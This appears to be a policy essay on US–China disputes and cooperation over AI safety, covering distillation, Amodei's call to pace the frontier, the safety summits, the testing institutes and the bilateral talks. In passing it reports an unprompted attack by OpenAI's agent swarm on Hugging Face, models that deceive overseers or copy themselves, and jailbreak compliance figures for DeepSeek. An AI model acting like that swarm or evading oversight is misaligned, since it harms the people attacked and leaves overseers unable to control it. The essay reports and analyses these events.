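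One complaint is about fraud. If the companies opened accounts under false names to get round a ban, they broke the terms of service, whether or not distillation itself is acceptable. However, the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The other complaint, about distillation itself, is weaker because American companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission.

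Distillation raises a real safety concern because it may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The copy might then help someone make a biological weapon when the original would refuse. A government worried only about this would be glad to see Chinese companies copy the safeguards too, and might even help them. American complaints about theft and a shrinking lead, however, are about who profits from the technology and who has it first. Chinese readers therefore have good reason to see the dispute as mainly commercial and strategic.

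### Amodei's essay and Beijing's answer

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to control them. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

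He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

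Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and could let the Communist Party dominate democracies militarily. He wanted to keep the restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

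Two days later a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about the essay. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest. The Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

The Global Times was right that the provisions amount to containment, since they would deny China chips so that it stays behind, and Amodei did not hide this. But the newspaper also treated his concern about safety as a pretext, which doesn't follow. The restrictions on China would help Anthropic, but he was also asking for outsiders inside his own company and limits on how fast it could improve its products, which would burden Anthropic just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

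Guo's answer was narrower than the editorial. He objected to Amodei's fears about China but did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and the next day he called for safeguards to keep it under control. Chinese officials also worry about who is ahead. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sees the lead that Amodei wants to keep as a danger in itself. That weekend he published an article that named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to cybersecurity, TVN24 reported. He thought American models were already being used as weapons.

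Judging by his own figures, Amodei needs China to slow down too. He thought that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. In the better of two futures that Anthropic sketched in May, American models would be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028, according to TokenFeed. If only the democracies slowed down, they could use up that entire lead. Amodei acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

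In the same essay, Amodei wrote that pacing the whole world "will require cooperation with China". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China and called for coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This is a serious reply to the view that the companies only want confrontation, but it is a hard offer to sell in Beijing because it rules out easing the controls in exchange for verified limits on Chinese development. Combining the two is still possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while CoCom, the Western embargo committee, was operating.

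In a policy paper from May, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, credited export controls with protecting their advantage in computing power, and said that democratic countries could then "shape the rules and norms" for these systems. The paper combines the three aims in dispute, which are restraining China, having democracies write the rules, and preventing catastrophe. Chinese critics can fairly cite it as evidence of the first two, but they would need other evidence to show that the company's worry about catastrophe, which it has voiced publicly for years, is insincere.

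### Safety advocates who doubt the value of a lead

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all broadly supported Amodei's essay, but none specifically addressed what it said about China. People who worry about AI risk disagree about the China part more than almost any other part of the plan.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier Amodei essay, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial approach is unlikely to end well. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country arms itself for defence, another sees this as aggression and arms itself too, and both end up less safe.

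Others doubt that anyone knows what a lead is worth. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that an AI system that would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country could be possible in theory without anyone knowing how hard it would be to build. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. This is a strong objection to Amodei in particular, because he also fears losing control of AI.

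Some supporters of a lead over China have no interest in using it for safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the race with China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. Someone who wants a lead in order to test models should welcome rules that require testing. The investor Marc Andreessen, however, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay that opposed safety rules. Amodei, by contrast, in November proposed laws on testing, audits and speed limits.

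The Center for American Progress suggested that Washington start with smaller steps, such as an emergency line for AI and an agreed definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing down. Neither step requires the United States and China to agree on who should be ahead.

### Which dangers the controls address

| Danger | Chip controls | The June order and limits on distillation |
|---|---|---|
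| China's armed forces get better AI | Meant to prevent this | Limits on distillation could slow it |
| A Chinese company builds a dangerous model and tests it badly | May delay it, but do not make the testing better | The same |
| An American company loses control of a model | No effect | No effect |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse an American model | No effect | The June order prevented it for about two weeks by cutting off nearly everybody |
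| Criminals or terrorists misuse a model that anyone can download | May delay Chinese models, no effect on others | Limits on distillation may delay some copies |
| Both countries cut corners because they are racing | Disputed: a lead may ease the pressure or make the rival hurry | Disputed in the same way |

Chip controls depend on how powerful a chip is and where it is going, not on how careful the buyer is. Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot freely buy the most advanced chips even though it has one of China's largest AI safety groups, while an American company that did no safety testing could buy as many as it could afford. Export controls would not have stopped the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July, because it belonged to an American company.

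## China at the AI safety summits

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip sales to China. Two weeks later Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared a stage there with a Chinese vice minister, and their governments signed a joint statement on the dangers of advanced AI. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. China was invited to all four, though not to every session.

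### The British dispute over the invitation

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI safety summit in June 2023 and wanted China to attend. Japan told Britain that it would not support inviting China, according to a Nikkei report cited by the Global Times. The report also mentioned proposals for separate meetings. Chinese observers told the Global Times that the G7 was increasingly giving in to American pressure over China, although the Nikkei report described a disagreement between two G7 members.

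Sunak also faced opposition in his own party. Britain invited China during a row over alleged spying in Parliament, according to LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to label China an official threat, while Downing Street insisted that Britain "must be in the room" with it. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to cancel the invitation. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control" and that no reasonable person expected it to keep any agreement made at such a summit, The Independent reported. She pointed out that Britain had already decided to remove Huawei from its 5G network.

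A week before the summit, Sunak answered critics of his decision to invite China. He said that a serious AI strategy meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He conceded that the invitation might not have been the easy choice.

Jonathan Berry, Britain's minister for AI, said in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit was about "ensuring the safety of our species", and not about advances in AI that Britain would want to share only with its allies. He was trying to reassure critics of the invitation to China, so he had a reason to stress the limits of cooperation. But the policy he described was also coherent, because a government can try to outdo a rival and still want that rival to take precautions.

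Chinese state media had a different worry, which China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) stated in its title that September. China ended up taking part in only some of the summit.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the opening session. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

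That day 28 countries and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and named both misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration is the clearest statement on catastrophic risk that both the United States and China signed at any of the four summits.

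The declaration committed China to very little. Its signatories agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them, but accepted that these policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration sets no test that a model has to pass and no limit on what anyone may build, so it does not support claim 3 of the containment reading, that Western rules would in fact hold China back.

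China also used the summit to promote its own ideas. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier, and asked for more representation for developing countries. Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) reported that Wu defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as an allusion to the chip controls. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentioned the Chinese initiative alongside those of South Korea and the African Union.

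China's position was much less clear on the second day, when Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" representatives. Britain did not list China among them, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, his ministry said the next day that he had been present and referred questions about the arrangements to the British. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had already said that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions. Reuters also suggested that Wu was absent from the public events because he was junior to the other participants.

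The more practical agreement came on the second day, when ten countries and the EU agreed with ten AI companies, none of them Chinese, to work together on testing new models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Governments planned to share results where they safely could and to "develop in due course shared standards", according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

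China did not support the testing agreement, and its technology ministry would not tell Reuters why. It may have refused to sign, or Britain may never have offered it the text. The British chair's summary attributes the agreement to the participants' "existing close partnership", which makes the second explanation a little more likely. China had signed a general warning on Wednesday, and on Thursday a group dominated by American allies agreed to develop the tests and standards that might give the warning some effect. If those standards become a condition of selling AI abroad, Chinese companies will have to meet tests their government did not help design.

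There were legitimate reasons to keep the testing group small. Testers need to know what useful advice on building a biological weapon looks like to judge whether a model can provide it, and governments do not share that knowledge freely. American companies would also have been less willing to give a group that included China access to their unreleased models. A government concerned only with preventing catastrophe might well have chosen the same ten partners, but it would have needed another way to get Chinese models tested.

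### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and used the same invitation list as the first, but invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders met online on 21 May and the ministers met in person the next day. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, confirms that China attended the ministers' sessions. Chinese academics and companies also took part, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

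The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the summit's three government texts. The same ten countries and the EU that had signed the testing agreement at Bletchley adopted the leaders' Seoul Declaration and an attached statement on safety science. China could not sign the declaration because it was not in the meeting. It might not have wanted to, since the leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values" and supported the G7's code for AI developers. They discussed safety in general terms and did not describe any catastrophe.

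The ministers were far more specific, saying that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also described models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They hoped to propose, in time for the Paris summit, what level of risk would count as severe.

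Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul ministerial statement. Of the 20 governments that the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists as participants, only China did not sign. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed, so the signatories were not only Western allies.

Neither China nor the hosts publicly explained why China did not sign the ministerial statement. China may have disliked the plans for external evaluations of advanced models, or the role given to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test such models, because it did not yet have one. It may also have objected to being asked to join a process whose leaders met without it. None of these explanations would show that Chinese officials thought the dangers were invented. But the statement was the most detailed account of catastrophic risk at any of the summits, and China's signature would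 have added to the evidence that it was concerned.

The Chinese company Zhipu went further than its government in Seoul. China Daily (2024) reported that 16 companies from countries including China and the United States made safety commitments there. Zhipu was the Chinese company among them, and its chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing two months earlier. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, but they applied equally to Zhipu and its American rivals.

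### Paris, February 2025

President Macron chaired France's AI Action Summit with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and gave investment, jobs and public-interest AI more attention than catastrophic risk. China took part fully and sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier much more senior than Wu, as Xi's special representative.

China joined about 60 countries in signing the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The signatories wanted AI to be open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and they praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and they did not adopt the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to prepare.

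Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. If that was its real reason for refusing to sign, Britain objected partly because the text was too weak on danger. Critics suspected that it also wanted to stay close to Washington.

The United States objected for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, criticised European rules for burdening American companies, and wanted American technology to remain the "gold standard" worldwide.

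Vance also warned other governments that working with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to take over its information infrastructure. He did not name China, but his references to cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment left little doubt about which country he meant. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop adversaries from gaining AI capabilities that threatened Americans.

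Vance's speech supports the first two claims of the containment reading, that the West openly wants to write the rules and to do so at China's expense. But it weakens claim 4, that concern about catastrophe is a pretext. Vance was as hostile to Beijing as any of his predecessors, yet he wanted less talk of safety. If safety had been mainly an American tool against China, he would have had good reason to keep using it.

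Vance was also suspicious of calls for safety rules, and said that when a large established company asked for them, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. His argument about Silicon Valley was the same one Lu Chuanying and his co-authors had made about Britain, and it is inconclusive in both cases.

The Paris speech is weak evidence about whether Biden's officials had been sincere about safety, because it came from a new administration that disliked regulation at home for reasons that had little to do with China. A sceptic could fairly say that the American government as a whole dropped its concern about safety rather easily, since it had signed two statements on severe risks in the previous 15 months.

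### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, and invited China even though the two countries were still repairing relations after a deadly border clash in 2020. The summit fell during the Lunar New Year holiday, and China apparently sent nobody of Zhang's rank.

This time China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the final declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. They supported AI that was "secure, trustworthy and robust", and welcomed voluntary projects on subjects such as access to AI, skills and scientific research. The declaration did not set out catastrophic risks or propose limits on advanced models. Because it did not commit them to any global governance of AI, American officials could sign it while telling the same summit that they rejected such governance.

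The broad agreement in New Delhi is therefore less impressive than the narrower one at Bletchley. It shows that the United States would sign an AI text alongside China, but the signatories had removed most of what they might have argued about.

### The network of AI safety institutes

At Bletchley, China and the other signatories promised to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on the safety of advanced AI. Six months later in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU described a network "among key partners". The governments that then built a network limited it to such partners.

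The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. Raimondo, who had said in 2021 that China must not write the rules for AI, was one of the hosts. The members planned to agree on how to test advanced models and interpret the results, and presented a first joint testing exercise.

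The network had a practical reason to leave China out, because China had no government body that clearly matched the other members' institutes. That does not fully explain the decision, since the network included Kenya, whose institute was hardly an established testing centre. The founders evidently chose partners they trusted. Their choice is better evidence for the containment reading than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, because common testing methods can turn into standards.

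The network did not become a powerful rule-maker. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among other tasks, the department told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American "dominance of international AI standards". In December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

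CAISI's new instructions gave Chinese critics a very clear statement of American ambition. One of its first prominent publications, in September 2025, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. It also compared the models' performance and cost, and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

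The jailbreaking result may be correct, and it is useful to anyone worried about misuse, including Chinese regulators. But Lutnick used it to argue for buying American. This is one of the few cases, at the summits or in the institutes that grew out of them, where a Western government clearly used safety testing against Chinese competitors. The administration had by then stopped presenting AI safety as a main purpose of its policy.

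During the Paris summit, China created the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Those involved include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed warnings about extinction. Its Chinese name puts "development" before *anquan* (safety or security) and uses "research network" rather than "association".

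The association gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact, and some of its members do serious work on testing advanced models. It is not a government agency and cannot make a Chinese company hand over a model before release, although the American and British institutes also relied mainly on voluntary agreements when they started. Its founders presented it to foreigners in Paris, so they presumably wanted recognition abroad as well as better research at home. The international network does not appear to have invited it to join.

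### Attendance and signatures

| Meeting | Who invited China | China's representatives | China's part | Text and China's position | Catastrophic risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | Britain | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister | Full, including a speech at the opening | Bletchley Declaration: signed | Yes, "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Bletchley, 2 November 2023 | Unclear: Britain did not list China | Wu, according to his ministry | Present, by its own account, but not in public events | Testing agreement: did not sign | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
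| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | Not invited | None | None | Seoul Declaration: could not sign | General references to safety |
| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Government officials, with academics and companies also at the summit | Attended | Ministerial statement: did not sign | Yes, weapons and evasion of human control |
| Paris, February 2025 | France | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Full | Summit statement: signed, while the US and Britain refused | No |
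| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Apparently no senior leader | Attended | Summit declaration: signed, as did the US and Britain | No |

### How much the invitations prove

Of these meetings, Bletchley is the hardest to explain if the West used AI safety only to contain China. In November 2023 nearly all the most capable models came from American companies, and ChatGPT sometimes did better than Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese, as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall. Any strict limit on the most advanced AI would have affected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first. Sunak could also have pleased Truss, and apparently Tokyo, by leaving China out. Instead he accepted a public quarrel in his own party to bring China to a meeting where its vice minister could criticise American policy.

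But a government can also invite a rival because it wants the rival's signature. After Bletchley, Sunak boasted that every country present had signed, "including the US and China", and that those who had doubted an agreement "were wrong" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). China's name made a British initiative look global. Britain had discourse power in the ordinary Chinese sense, because it had chosen the topic, published the background papers and chaired the discussions, and China had no part in the leaders' agreement that followed.

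Both explanations can be true, and the invitation does not show how much each motive mattered. It rules out only the extreme version of claim 4, that concern about catastrophe was only a means of excluding or restraining China.

The later decisions give more reason for suspicion. Western governments let China join the general discussions but kept it out of the groups that would design tests. Secrecy partly explains this, but not why they could not have shared less sensitive work, such as how to report results or what counts as a serious incident. China's record is also mixed. It declined the Seoul ministers' statement, which dealt with catastrophe in detail, but signed the Paris text, which did not mention it. These choices do not prove that China cared about the summits only for prestige, just as its exclusion from the testing groups does not prove Western bad faith.

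The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called Britain's invitation to China "politically challenging but ultimately correct" and observed that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community since Bletchley. The summit may have contributed to that growth, although Chinese scientists had begun warning of such risk before it.

Some Americans were as suspicious of China's attendance as Chinese scholars were of the invitation. Drexel thought Beijing might be joining safety discussions to buy time for its own AI industry. He also suggested that if export controls made it impossible for China to keep up, its leaders might push for strict international safety rules to slow the United States down.

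## US–China talks on AI risk and votes at the United Nations

The hosts of the safety summits decided which meetings China could attend, but in direct talks and in the UN General Assembly, China has the same standing as the United States. The two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in 2024 and then let them lapse for two years. Over the same period, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and later voted against appointing the members of the Assembly's scientific panel on AI.

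### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was their counterpart, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

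Both governments called the talks constructive, but each also complained about the other in its public account. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese said they had taken "a stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" in AI, according to a translation quoted by RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement (China-US Focus, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, 2024).

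In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The White House's list of participants makes this explanation less convincing. China's delegation included its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and two policy officials led the American delegation.

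A simpler explanation is that China wanted to discuss chip controls and the United States did not. The topic was at least partly relevant, since Chhabra himself later testified that chips were central to whether China caught up.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, although the two governments' accounts usually differed.

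MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement, and think the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The statement also leaves a lot open, since a president with a few minutes to act on a machine's false alarm would still control the decision in the sense Biden and Xi used. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to join.

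Even so, the statement applies equally to both countries, and each should be pleased if the other takes it seriously. It is a clear case of risk reduction, and Washington agreed to it about two weeks before tightening the chip controls again. American officials were evidently able to restrain China's AI industry while working with China on a shared danger.

### The talks resume, May 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risk again for about two years after Geneva, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about such talks and more focused on chips.

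Anthropic's Claude Mythos model helped bring the United States and China to agree to talks on AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model publicly. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it against the financial system. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from such groups. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that they would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not say which issues it would cover, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

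Bessent also said the United States would build its own best practices and values into AI models and "then roll those out to the world", as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. The first remark is one of the best quotations Chinese critics have, and it is strong evidence for claim 1 of the containment reading, that Western governments openly want to write the rules. Unlike most such statements, it came in an interview about safety.

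It is much weaker evidence for claim 4, that concern about catastrophe is a pretext. Bessent described the danger of criminals using an American product, and they could attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York.

Chinese experts welcomed the talks but set conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours common methods of testing models, said China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and that global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. CICIR, the security ministry's think tank, had accused Washington of containment in 2025. It now warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of governance.

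Some American proposals gave Cai reason to worry. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this approach and want technical experts to exchange information about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with building weapons, without bargaining over limits. They warn against using safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to press Chinese companies to stop releasing open models, because Beijing would see either as an indirect way of holding China back.

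They would also keep export controls off the agenda. This would stop Washington from offering chips in exchange for limits on Chinese models, but it would also stop China from using the talks to repeat the complaint it had raised in Geneva about the American restrictions.

Access to Mythos was another difficult subject. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to repair their systems, and the group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. There was good reason for caution, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But excluding Chinese organisations left the country's hospitals and banks with less help against a danger that American officials were describing as shared.

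### The incident channel and the Super Intelligence Dialogue

Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, where their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

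Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives almost the same account as the White House, except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's official release called it the "China-U.S. AI dialogue". If shared vocabulary is a source of discourse power, Beijing accepted the American proposal for talks without giving Washington much of that power.

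Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He was probably thinking of the chip controls.

Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests how the channel might work. If the agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a quick message from Washington could have prevented retaliation. But the message would have worked only if Washington admitted that an American company had lost control of its system and Beijing believed the explanation.

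Either government gives up very little by setting up the channel. Sending a warning through it would be embarrassing and might reveal what a secret model could do, so a warning would be far better evidence of concern about accidents than the agreement is.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He said the dialogue should protect against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

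At Bletchley and in the network of AI safety institutes, Western governments had kept joint work on testing among themselves. An exchange with China would change that, but its value would depend on what the Americans shared. They could easily share a list of dangers to test for. The test questions about biological weapons would be more useful but harder to share safely.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military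 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a promise not to launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone that chooses its own target would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one. Neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

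The Chinese account was more general than Bessent's. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Even a firm promise of human involvement might not ensure human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless their governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make.

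Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. But a day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

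Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Bessent had just argued for keeping that advantage, telling CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

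### Whether the dialogue has met

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse, including by China | Objection to American restrictions | No joint statement |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same | Matching statements, not a formal agreement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | A dialogue on AI, with no subject named | An agreement to talk |
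| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An "AI dialogue" and a channel for incidents | Matching outcomes, without details of how the channel works |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, and later "joint guardrails" | AI under human control in general | No written text on AI |

In May Bessent predicted that talks would begin within four to eight weeks. Both governments described the exchange planned for November as the "next" one, so they may have counted the discussion in New York on 20 September as the first. Their presidents then discussed AI in Shenzhen. But by late November the dialogue does not appear to have met separately, with its own delegations and agenda, as officials had in Geneva. The two sides had still not settled the details of the incident channel on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according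 to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

So far, the talks have produced promises to talk further, an agreed channel with no public rules for its use, and an oral understanding on military AI that only the American side has described in detail. They have not limited what either country can build, so they do not support claim 3, that Western rules would in fact hold China back.

### Two UN resolutions

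In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's. The Assembly adopted the American one in March without a vote, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would help countries develop, and for governments not to use systems that could not comply with international human rights law.

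The Chinese resolution passed in July, also without a vote, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. It focused on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. It also called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, the term the Chinese Foreign Ministry uses when it objects to American restrictions.

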